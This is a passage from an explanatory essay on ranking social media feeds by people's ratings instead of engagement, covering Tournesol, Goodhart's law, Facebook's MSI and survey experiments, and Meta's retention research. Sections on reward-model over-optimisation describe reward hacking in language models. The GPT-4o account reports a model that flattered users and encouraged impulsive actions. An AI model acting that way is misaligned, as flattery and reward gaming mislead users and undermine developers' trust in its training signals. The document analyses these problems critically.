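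Some of the notes may have gone unpublished because they were worse. Adding the second scale to the model didn't raise their iₙ, so it wouldn't get them published under the current rule, but it would show who supports them, which the present system can't do. For a feed, the equivalent might be a post about a hospital's mistakes that patients who already distrust hospitals find valuable, whether they are on the left or the right.

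The rule also needs enough raters on each side. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Greek notes had been published less often because too few people rated them. A platform that rewarded agreement in every language would have to recruit raters for the smaller languages.

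Broad agreement is also an imperfect measure of benefit. A post that helps people with a rare illness may mean nothing to anyone else, so a rule based on wide approval would pass over it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranker that favoured posts with likely appeal to both parties had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

### Comparing videos on Tournesol

A 4 from a strict rater may reflect a higher opinion than a 5 from a generous one. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a maths video that scores low on reliability only because mathematicians are demanding reviewers. The Tournesol platform deals with this by asking contributors to compare two videos instead of scoring each alone.

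Contributors move a slider towards the video they think "should be largely recommended". They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including "encourages better habits" and "entertaining and relaxing". The main question is about what others should see, so the answers are closer to "good for the world" than to "good for me".

To turn comparisons into scores, Tournesol uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. In the standard version, each video has a score θ, and the probability that a contributor prefers video A to video B is

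1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The model finds the scores that best fit the contributor's comparisons. Tournesol's version also uses how far the contributor moved the slider.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how the site then combines contributors' scores. The site puts the scores on a common scale and takes roughly the 20th percentile, the level that about four-fifths of contributors' scores reach or exceed. In the two-post example, this gives post A a 1 and post B a 3, so B ranks higher. The designers chose this setting to favour videos that nearly everyone thinks are good over those that half the community loves and the other half hates.

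Tournesol also has to stop people from voting through fake accounts. It gives the most trust to contributors with an email address from a domain where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization's. These contributors can vouch for others, and people without enough trust still get a limited vote. This makes manipulation harder but favours employees of recognised institutions and their acquaintances.

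By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. On average, each user made about 19 comparisons and each video appeared in about 11. The dataset is large for a volunteer project but tiny beside YouTube. Contributors choose which videos to compare, and Tournesol assumes that only 15% of those videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video. Its scores can help people find good videos, but they are of little use for judging the ordinary ones that fill most feeds.

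### Letting viewers set the weights

A platform can also leave the choice to each viewer. The 2025 study *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* used GPT-4o to score posts from people's own X feeds on each of the 19 values, on a scale of 0 to 6. In one experiment, 250 people used sliders to give values weights between −1 and 1, which were then applied as in a value formula.

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser, rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, scores 5 − 1 = 4. A post about a colleague's promotion, rated 1 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores 1 − 3 = −2 and drops down the feed.

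Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the original X feeds most strongly expressed pleasure and novelty. On a measure that gave more weight to posts near the top, values centred on the individual averaged 4.14 and those centred on society averaged 1.55. With people's settings applied, the group of values that includes caring and equality rose by 4.47, while the group that includes power and wealth rose by 1.27.

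These choices may show what people want, or only what they would like to want. The settings tended to match the values people had reported in a questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.39, but both are self-reports and could share a bias towards respectable answers. Each person used the sliders in a single session, so nobody had to keep using the feed they chose. Viewers also controlled only the weights, not the labels. GPT-4o decided what counted as "caring", for example, and *Whose Values?* found that people disagree about caring more than about most other values.

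MySky has tested the idea outside the laboratory. Users can choose where posts come from and set the balance between predicted engagement and constructiveness, and a "Why Am I Seeing This?" feature explains why each post appears. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026. That shows real demand, but not where people set the sliders, how long they stay or whether they feel better. MySky's score builds on classifiers from Jigsaw's Perspective API, which it may soon need to replace.

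Written instructions give people more freedom than sliders. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) let 15 Bluesky users describe the feed they wanted, and a language model then found and scored posts to match. The participants discovered new posts and filtered out irrelevant or toxic ones, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it. People who won't make that effort will get whatever the platform has chosen.

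### The charge of paternalism

Many engineers object that ranking by wellbeing is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. Suppose a man reads about unsolved murders every night. Raters decide that such posts are bad for people, and his feed starts showing him posts about hiking trails instead. He is an adult, he didn't ask for the change, and the raters know nothing about him. He may not notice that someone has decided for him.

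Supporters of ratings reply that platform staff also choose the weights on engagement, and that no fact about the viewer determines what those weights should be. Tech and Social Cohesion states that "there are no neutral recommender systems". Pleasure and novelty are strong in people's X feeds, which supports this view but doesn't show how much of that strength came from the ranking and how much from what people post.

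The reply shows that engagement ranking isn't neutral, but it doesn't answer the charge of paternalism. A company that favours replies because they keep people on the app isn't overriding anyone's choice for their own good. It may be doing something worse, but that is a separate complaint. Engagement ranking also responds to what the man does. If he stops reading about murders, his feed will change, whereas a rater's label stays the same however he behaves.

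The objection also applies to fewer ratings than its supporters suppose. It is strongest against labels from raters who claim to know what is good for a stranger. It is much weaker against viewer ratings, since a feed ranked by a viewer's own answers reflects that viewer's judgement, though the platform still picks the question and predicts most of the answers. It doesn't apply to labels that protect someone other than the viewer. Demoting a clip that mocks a disabled teenager is for the teenager's sake, so a viewer who objects needs a different argument, such as one about free speech.

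Sliders resolve most of the objection for people who use them, but somebody still has to set the starting position, and most people in the 2023 experiment on X had been using the default feed. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about defaults. A platform can test its default by explaining the rule to users and letting them turn it off. A wellbeing ranking is hard to call an imposition if most people keep it after hearing how it works, but the critics are right if the platform expects users to turn it off once they know.

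The same test should apply to engagement defaults. Few platforms tell people how much a reply counts in ranking, or offer a feed in which it counts for less.

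## What happens when a rating becomes the target

Even ratings from well-chosen people can become less informative once a platform ranks by them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

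In a feed, this can happen in three ways. The ranking model can promote posts whose ratings it has overestimated, creators can learn to make posts that score well without being any better, and the feed can change the people who give the ratings.

### How much of a high score is real

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure as the sum of the true goal and an error. For a feed, the measure is a post's predicted rating and the goal is its true value to the viewer. (Hoang also helped to design Tournesol.)

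Suppose that value and error are independent, average zero, and both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. A post scores 3. Value and error have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of the score on average, and the post's expected value is 1.5. The general rule is

expected value = score × a ÷ (a + b)

where a is the variance of true value and b the variance of the error. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts value from score, which is their covariance (a) divided by the variance of the score (a + b). If creators' gaming triples the error variance to 3, a post that scores 3 has an expected value of only 3 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

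Gaming also makes high scores more common. Suppose the platform shows only the top 1% of posts:

| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 1 | 3 |
| Expected value of a post that scores 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Average score of the top 1% | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Average true value of the top 1% | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Staff who looked only at predicted ratings would see a large improvement while the feed got worse. But a value of 1.3 is well above average, so choosing posts by the gamed rating would still be much better than choosing them at random.

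That conclusion assumes that gaming is unrelated to quality, but people with poor posts may have the most to gain from gaming the rating. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the multiplier as (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c) when value and error have a covariance of c. With a at 1, b at 3 and c at −1.2, the multiplier is −0.125. A post that scores 3 then has an expected value of about −0.4, so a high score is a sign of a bad post.

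### Errors with heavy tails

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one. The number of shares per post is heavy-tailed, with most posts getting a few shares and a handful getting millions.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors have much heavier tails than true value, the highest-scoring items are on average no better than items picked at random. This happens because an extreme score usually comes from one very large error, whatever the item's true value. If errors are normally distributed instead, an extreme score usually comes from a large value and a large error together.

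El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that stricter selection can also make the outcome worse. When true value has an upper limit and errors are heavy-tailed, average value first rises and then falls as selection gets stricter. As a rough guide, they suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1 ÷ ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, that would mean selecting at least the top 14%. X shows about 35 of 1,700 candidate posts, or 2%, which would need a correlation of 0.9998, far higher than any survey model achieves.

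Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit can't produce this kind of failure. A predicted rating on a scale from 1 to 5 can be at most four points too high, while a count of comments or shares has no such limit. But the scale also hides exceptional value. A post that sends someone to a doctor in time may be worth more than a thousand pleasant ones, and it still gets a 5. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a measure remains useful when the goal has heavier tails than the error, but a five-point scale discards most of that advantage.

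### Errors in the predicted rating

A reward model learns from ratings of posts that the old feed showed. Suppose viewers rated videos of people rescuing dogs highly, but the old feed contained almost no staged rescues and no viewer rated one. The reward model will probably score staged rescues highly too. A ranking model trained to raise that score will then fill the feed with them.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in language models, where they call it over-optimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how, as training continues, the language model's answers become less like those the reward model learned from. The reward model becomes inaccurate, and its score keeps rising after people have stopped preferring the new answers.

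In the classic 2023 experiment, Leo Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against those smaller models. True reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the language model's distance from the original model, but eventually fell. They measured distance by KL divergence, which is zero if two models behave identically and grows as their outputs diverge. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a distance of about 1.4, and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9.

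Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the result depends on the amount of rating data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could produce. This peak grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M fitted far worse. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

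This growth is slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the safe distance from the original model should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify moving only about 2.3 units further. A platform would do worse than these experiments suggest, because the researchers found the peak using the true rewards, which a platform can't see.

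Better raters may not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests than those that score immediately. But this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when another model is trained to maximize their scores. A language model's ratings may therefore be a poor target for a ranking model even if they closely match people's ratings on a fixed sample of posts.

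Kuaishou's engineers saw a similar rise and fall when they increased the weight on survey preferences in training. The fall could be due to over-optimisation, or the survey preferences may have begun to displace what the model had learned from users' behaviour.

### When the ratings themselves mislead

These experiments treat the large model's ratings as correct by definition, so only imitations of them can be wrong. People's ratings can also be wrong, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

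OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names several possible causes of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

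The reward model may have predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings quite accurately. People like agreement, so more accurate predictions would have made the model trained with it more sycophantic. Ranking a feed by answers to "Did you enjoy this?" carries the same risk, because viewers may enjoy posts that confirm their opinions.

OpenAI's tests also failed to stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But those user tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings of that kind. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the positive results despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

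### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A ranking model can choose only from the posts that people make, and creators change what they make when the ranking changes. The best-documented example is Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in January 2018. Hagey and Horwitz used internal documents to describe the switch in their 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

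Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a way to improve people's wellbeing. He cited research indicating that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people than interacting with each other. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but for that time to be more valuable.

The documents show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff never fully worked out why, but they feared that users would eventually leave.

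Facebook could not observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it counted interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about what its feed ranking rewarded. His example was the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals struggled to reach readers.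 Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder, and that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts.

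By some measures the change succeeded. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. This is compatible with the small rise in overall satisfaction that Cunningham and colleagues report, because someone can be a little happier with Facebook overall and still think its posts have got worse.

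Staff proposed several fixes, including removing "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Removing it reduced false content in early tests on civic and health posts, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, which Facebook had adopted two years earlier as a stand-in for wellbeing.

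Much of this evidence comes from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a party that campaigns negatively may want to blame an algorithm for it. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. That is true, but it doesn't address what the company's own researchers had said, that publishers and parties were changing what they posted.

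MSI was an engagement signal, and a rating would probably have done better on BuzzFeed's post, since people who argue under a post don't necessarily think it was worth their time. But creators could learn to please raters too. They might stage acts of kindness, or ask viewers to answer "yes" if a survey appears. When a language model does the rating, a publisher who knows the rubric could use another model to rewrite a hostile post until it sounds curious and respectful.

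### How ranking changes what people post

Researchers usually ask whether a ranked feed changes the beliefs of the person viewing it. Clementson (2026) argues that ranking also gradually changes the posts available to everyone, because it rewards some messages and people learn what spreads. His commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* in November 2026.

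This would help explain how experiments could find small effects on viewers even if ranking did serious damage. As the workshop report also warned, experiments on individuals miss changes in what publishers produce, because the treatment and control groups choose from the same supply of posts. The comparison therefore misses any harm ranking has already done to that supply, and would also miss any improvement.

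The evidence that creators adapt is mixed. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by US congressional candidates in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and impeachment got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly discussed the issues voters cared about. Even those who gained the most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them, partly because the gains shrank with repetition.

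This is good evidence that not everyone simply follows engagement. However, the study measured topics, whereas the Polish party had changed its tone, and a candidate can write about health care much more angrily without changing the subject. Candidates also need votes, so they have more reason to hold back than a publisher whose income depends on traffic.

What ordinary users see seems to affect what they post. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people who saw fewer of them wrote less toxic posts themselves. If a platform made this change for everyone, the effect could compound, since people's posts appear in each other's feeds.

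### When the feed changes its raters

Ratings depend on what viewers are used to. After six months of watching spectacular stunts, a viewer may rate an ordinary cycling video 3 when she would once have rated it 4. The platform would treat the lower rating as a sign that she prefers stunts and show her more of them, even though its feed helped create that preference.

Feeds can change what people think. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with about 1,500 participants. Simple changes to how posts were sampled and ranked affected the beliefs people formed. Someone with new beliefs may also change their mind about which posts are informative.

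El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a small simulation of this problem. Each post is a number, and the user has a natural taste of 0.2. After every post, the user says whether they would like a higher or lower number, and the algorithm adjusts the next one. But the user's stated taste is a blend of their natural taste and everything the feed has shown them. In the designers' tests, natural taste still makes up half of the blend after 50 posts. The simulation's actual user is more impressionable, and natural taste makes up only 9% of their blend.

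The researchers tried 100,000 versions of the algorithm. Scores in the tests correlated at 0.8 with scores for the real user, but the version that did best in the tests scored only 986 with the real user, while the best version available scored 56,539. A platform that tests algorithms on old ratings faces the same risk, because those ratings come from people the new feed hasn't yet influenced.

The collapse is so large partly because of how the example is scored. One perfect match between a post and the user's current taste adds 100,000 points, more than the best version's total, so tiny differences in accuracy have huge effects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

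A feed can also change who rates it by driving some users away. Suppose 70 of 100 users are satisfied and 30 are not. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the share of satisfied users rises from 70% to 82%, although the feed is no better for anyone.

### Safeguards and their limits

The most direct safeguard against errors in the predicted rating is to keep collecting ratings on the changed feed. Once viewers have rated some staged dog rescues, the reward model can learn to score them lower. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with language models over four rounds. In each round they collected preferences on the latest model's answers from a larger model instead of human judges, retrained the reward model and optimised the language model against it again.

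Over-optimisation generally declined from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training on the ratings from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Starting each round from the original model was also safer than continuing from the latest one, which often failed to recover from early mistakes. A platform should therefore keep its old ratings and be ready to retrain its ranking model from an earlier version.

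Ackermann and colleagues offer a correction that needs no new ratings. They give more weight to existing ratings of the kinds of answers that the new model produces more often than the old one. If a new feed showed cookery videos three times as often as the old one, each old rating of a cookery video would count three times. This improved results for summaries and chatbots. But it can't help with posts that the old feed never showed, because those posts have no ratings to reweight.

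Neither method would have prevented the GPT-4o episode. Fresh thumbs-up ratings would have kept favouring flattery, because users liked it.

That requires a question the platform never trains on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to check a model against held-out human judgements, because a high reward score isn't enough. A platform could train on "Was this worth your time?" and test by asking "Are you glad you saw this?" a day later. Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 worked this way, and they revealed a problem that hadn't shown up in the MSI points.

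The held-out question has to differ enough from the training question to have different errors. Flattering posts would probably do well on both "Did you like this?" and "Would you recommend this?" The question also loses its independence if staff use it to decide what to launch. Suppose they test twenty new rankings that are all equally good. By luck alone, the top scorer will look about 1.9 standard errors better than average. Retesting the winner on new people removes this bias, but after years of such decisions, the held-out question will have become a target as well.

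Another safeguard is a penalty for moving far from the original model, which developers of language models usually base on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward is a count of shares, and one in a million views on the old feed went to a post with 10,000 shares. A new model that raises this to one in a thousand increases the average reward by about 10. The KL divergence is less than 0.01, because 99.9% of the feed is unchanged. With a rating from 1 to 5, the same change would add at most 0.004, so the penalty works much better with bounded ratings.

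Training usually starts from a feed ranked by engagement, so a penalty for moving away from that feed preserves its faults as well as its strengths. Language models mostly don't have this additional problem. A platform that wants to change its feed a great deal has to use a weak penalty, and it needs more ratings to do that safely.

Staff can detect problems that develop slowly by keeping a control group on the old ranking for a year or more. Facebook, for example, did not see a drop in activity until two years after it removed quality scores. Staff can also test whether the feed has changed its raters by showing identical posts to the control group and to people on the new ranking. If one group gives consistently lower ratings, the feeds must have changed people's standards or driven different people away. Staff can separate these explanations by checking who left each group.

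Control groups can't show how creators have adapted because, as Clementson's argument implies, people on the old ranking still see posts written for the new one. To measure this adaptation, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or language communities and leave others alone, so that most creators write for only one system. There are few such communities, and an election or a war in one of them could easily hide the effect. It would be cheaper to have raters score random samples of posts written before and after the change, without knowing when each was written, and to include posts that the feed showed to almost no one. This wouldn't prove that the ranking caused a difference, but it might have revealed one party's move to 80% negative posts before the party reported it.

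## What ranking by ratings costs a platform

Long control groups, fresh surveys and independent raters all cost money, but a platform may worry more about losing visits. Ranking by ratings shows people some posts they are less likely to click on. One side expects people to open such a feed less often, because the posts that draw them in are often ones they rate poorly. The other side expects people to keep using it for longer, because they eventually tire of a feed that wastes their time.

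In 2020 Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue from advertising. If revenue had been proportional to use, a 0.1% fall in use would have cost about $86 million a year. The publisher of *Broken Code*, Jeff Horwitz's book about the company, says Facebook's leaders were unwilling to accept the losses from fixing the platform, which were "often measured in tenths of a percent of user engagement".

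The Knight-Georgetown Institute thinks companies whose services some users pay for, such as LinkedIn and Hinge, have more reason to care about lasting value. A subscriber who visits less often still pays the same fee.

### The "bad for the world" experiment

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts in their feeds were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes what happened next, based on an internal summary leaked to the *New York Times*.

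Facebook's team trained a model on the answers to predict whether users would consider a post bad for the world. Posts that scored high on this prediction, called "P(Bad for the World)", were moved down the feed. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls each visit a session, and its executives watched the number of sessions closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote, explaining why it tried a different approach.

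The second version demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

The number of sessions therefore limited how much the ratings could count. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the newspaper that the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with the leaked summary, since a decision can have several reasons and the reason given in the summary was sessions, not time spent.

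Roose and colleagues don't report the size of the fall in sessions or the length of either test. The second version may also have caused a fall too small to detect. The question asked whether a post was good or bad for the world, not whether it was good for the viewer. Someone can call a furious post about an election bad for the world and still come back to argue under it, so the experiment doesn't show how ranking by a true wellbeing rating would affect sessions.

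Roddy Lindsay, who runs a health services company, argued in The Information that week that training on surveys had enormous promise if Facebook would risk a short-term loss. Nobody outside the company knows whether the loss would have been short. Facebook could have found out by running the stronger version for a year, but the newspaper's account doesn't mention a test like that.

Employees had a similar argument after the presidential election that November, when Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its secret quality scores for news publishers. The change made CNN and NPR more visible and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", although its effect on time spent was unclear. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

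### Which posts a rating pushes down

Both sides may be right about different kinds of posts. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts, such as clickbait, spam and misleading headlines, from sensitive ones, such as nudity, abuse and extremely partisan politics. Both kinds attract engagement, but demoting low-quality posts tends to raise retention, while demoting sensitive posts often lowers it.

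The effect on visits therefore depends partly on the survey question. Cunningham writes that platforms have often been disappointed to find users fairly positive about sensitive posts. Ranking by a question about personal interest would therefore not demote many of those posts. The "bad for the world" question is about a post's wider effects, so using it probably demotes more of them, which could explain the lost sessions. By contrast, engagement rose when Facebook ranked Reels with UTIS, which predicts whether a video matches the viewer's interests.

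Estimates of the loss from removing sensitive posts vary widely. Cunningham cites a 2023 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which filtering out the most toxic 7% of Facebook content reduced the amount people consumed by 20%. For every post the researchers hid, people would have seen almost two fewer of the remaining posts. Cunningham finds that implausibly high and suspects that people dropped out of the treatment and control groups at different rates. He estimates that typical effects on retention are closer to 0.1% or less.

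He also says that content moderation often makes up around 5% of a platform's total costs. Companies do pay to limit some posts that people come back for, although advertisers, regulators and app stores give them reasons besides their users' welfare.

A platform that demotes posts too broadly can also reduce views of good ones. When Facebook reduced political content, engagement didn't increase, according to documents from the *Wall Street Journal* that Social Media Today summarises. Views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones.

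### Meta's question about coming back

A platform could avoid the conflict by finding a rating that predicts visits. In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta's researchers asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They answered on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The survey appeared at random, even after videos people had skipped, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

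Separate surveys asked whether a video matched people's interests (58,872 answers) and whether it was worth their time (76,263 answers). The researchers weighted all the answers to correct for who responds.

To compare the questions, the researchers averaged each person's answers within a subject, such as learning or fashion, and correlated the averages. Intention to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest. It correlated more strongly with "worth your time" than with interest for videos about motivation, learning and DIY (0.69 against 0.55), but more strongly with interest for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.65 against 0.51). At a correlation of 0.63, one average accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other, so the questions overlap but can't replace each other.

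The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. Their basic model used 28 days of past activity, that day's activity, the person's reactions to the video, and facts about the video and the person. They added the answers to one survey question at a time:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | AUC for people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
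| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With interest | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only intention to return made a statistically significant difference. It had an advantage because the question was about the outcome the model was predicting. The answer may also reflect the person more than the video. Someone who plans to open the app tomorrow can answer "very likely" after almost any video, while someone about to go hiking for a week might not. Such answers would predict return well without showing which videos bring people back.

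To use the question in ranking, Meta trained a simple model to predict whether a person would give one of the two "likely" answers or one of the two "unlikely" ones. It left neutral answers out of the training. The predicted probability of a "likely" answer, p, then changes a video's score as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p).
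- Otherwise the score stays the same.

A video with a p of 0.08 therefore loses 0.30β, while one with a p of 0.37 loses only 0.01β. The graded penalty is sensible because Meta aimed for only 60% precision at the lower threshold. At that precision, viewers would have come back for about two in five of the demoted videos.

Meta tested this ranking for 14 days:

| Measure | Change, with 95% margin |
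|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% ± 0.026 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% ± 1.3 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% ± 0.095 |
| Reported content | −1.36% ± 0.11 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825% ± 0.075 |
| Rate of skipping videos | −0.188% ± 0.085 |
| Rate of liking videos | +0.169% ± 0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052% ± 0.039 |

The paper reports these changes in percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so they are more likely relative changes. If so, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time about every 11 months. The true gain could be as small as 0.004%. The paper lists only statistically significant changes, so other measures may not have changed.

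The falls in complaints are much larger and more certain. They are good evidence that the ranking removed unwanted videos without immediately reducing visits, but there is only weak evidence that it brings people back more often. The paper doesn't report whether people's survey answers improved.

The survey answer greatly improved predictions of who would return, yet ranking by it hardly changed how often people visited. This small effect would be expected if the answers mostly describe the person, but it could also have arisen because the ranking adjusted only videos with high or low predictions and used predicted answers instead of real ones.

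### How platforms choose their questions

These cases suggest that platforms tend to keep the ratings that suit their business. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" ranking until it no longer reduced sessions. Meta compared three questions and built a ranking on the one that best predicted whether users would return. Cunningham and colleagues report that only some platforms' survey models tracked long-term retention. If companies usually keep the models that track retention and drop the rest, most published gains will come from ratings that were already close to their commercial aims.

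Suppose a platform tests six questions, and ranking by the ratings from each one changes sessions by +0.3%, +0.1%, 0, −0.1%, −0.3% and −0.6%. On average, ranking by ratings lowers sessions by 0.1%. If the platform launches and publishes only the two rankings that raise sessions, outsiders will see an average gain of 0.2%.

This selection effect is inferred from a few cases. No public document appears to show a platform dropping a question about wellbeing because it failed to predict retention. Platforms also choose some wordings to help detect posts they already want to demote, which could favour questions that reduce visits when used for ranking.

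Defenders of retention can reply that this kind of selection is good for users. Jonathan Stray argued to Hendrix that people return to what serves them. If so, a question that doesn't predict whether users return may not measure anything they value.

If this reply were right, people's "worth your time" answers should have helped predict who came back, but in Meta's own results they didn't. A defender could answer that one video hardly affects whether someone opens an app the next day, while months of worthwhile videos might. That is reasonable, but if so, next-day return is a poor basis for choosing survey questions.

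A fairer test would choose the question on other grounds, such as how well its answers match people's views of their time on the platform a month later. The platform would then rank by those answers for a year, track retention, and publish the result even if retention fell.

### What a two-week test can show

Even a carefully chosen question could look like a failure in a short test. *Notifications* (2023), by five Meta data scientists, describes an experiment in which Facebook sent people only a few notifications, such as those it expected them to rate 5 out of 5. People visited less at first, but over the year-long experiment, visits slowly recovered and then passed their old level.

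Longer tests of Facebook's quality scores and YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos also gave different results from shorter ones. But notifications interrupt people, unlike posts in a feed, so a feed ranked by ratings might not produce the same recovery.

| Test | What it favoured | Length | Use | Ratings or complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad for the world", first version | Posts that people wouldn't call bad for the world | Not reported | Sessions fell | Less objectionable content; ratings not reported |
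| "Bad for the world", second version | The same, with weaker demotion | Not reported | No fall in sessions or time | More objectionable content than in the first version |
| Retentive Relevance | Videos people would return for | 14 days | Sessions up 0.030% | Reported content down 1.36%; ratings not reported |
| Kuaishou's EASQ | Videos people were satisfied with | 7 days | Watch time up about 0.5% | "Satisfied" answers up 0.5–0.9% |
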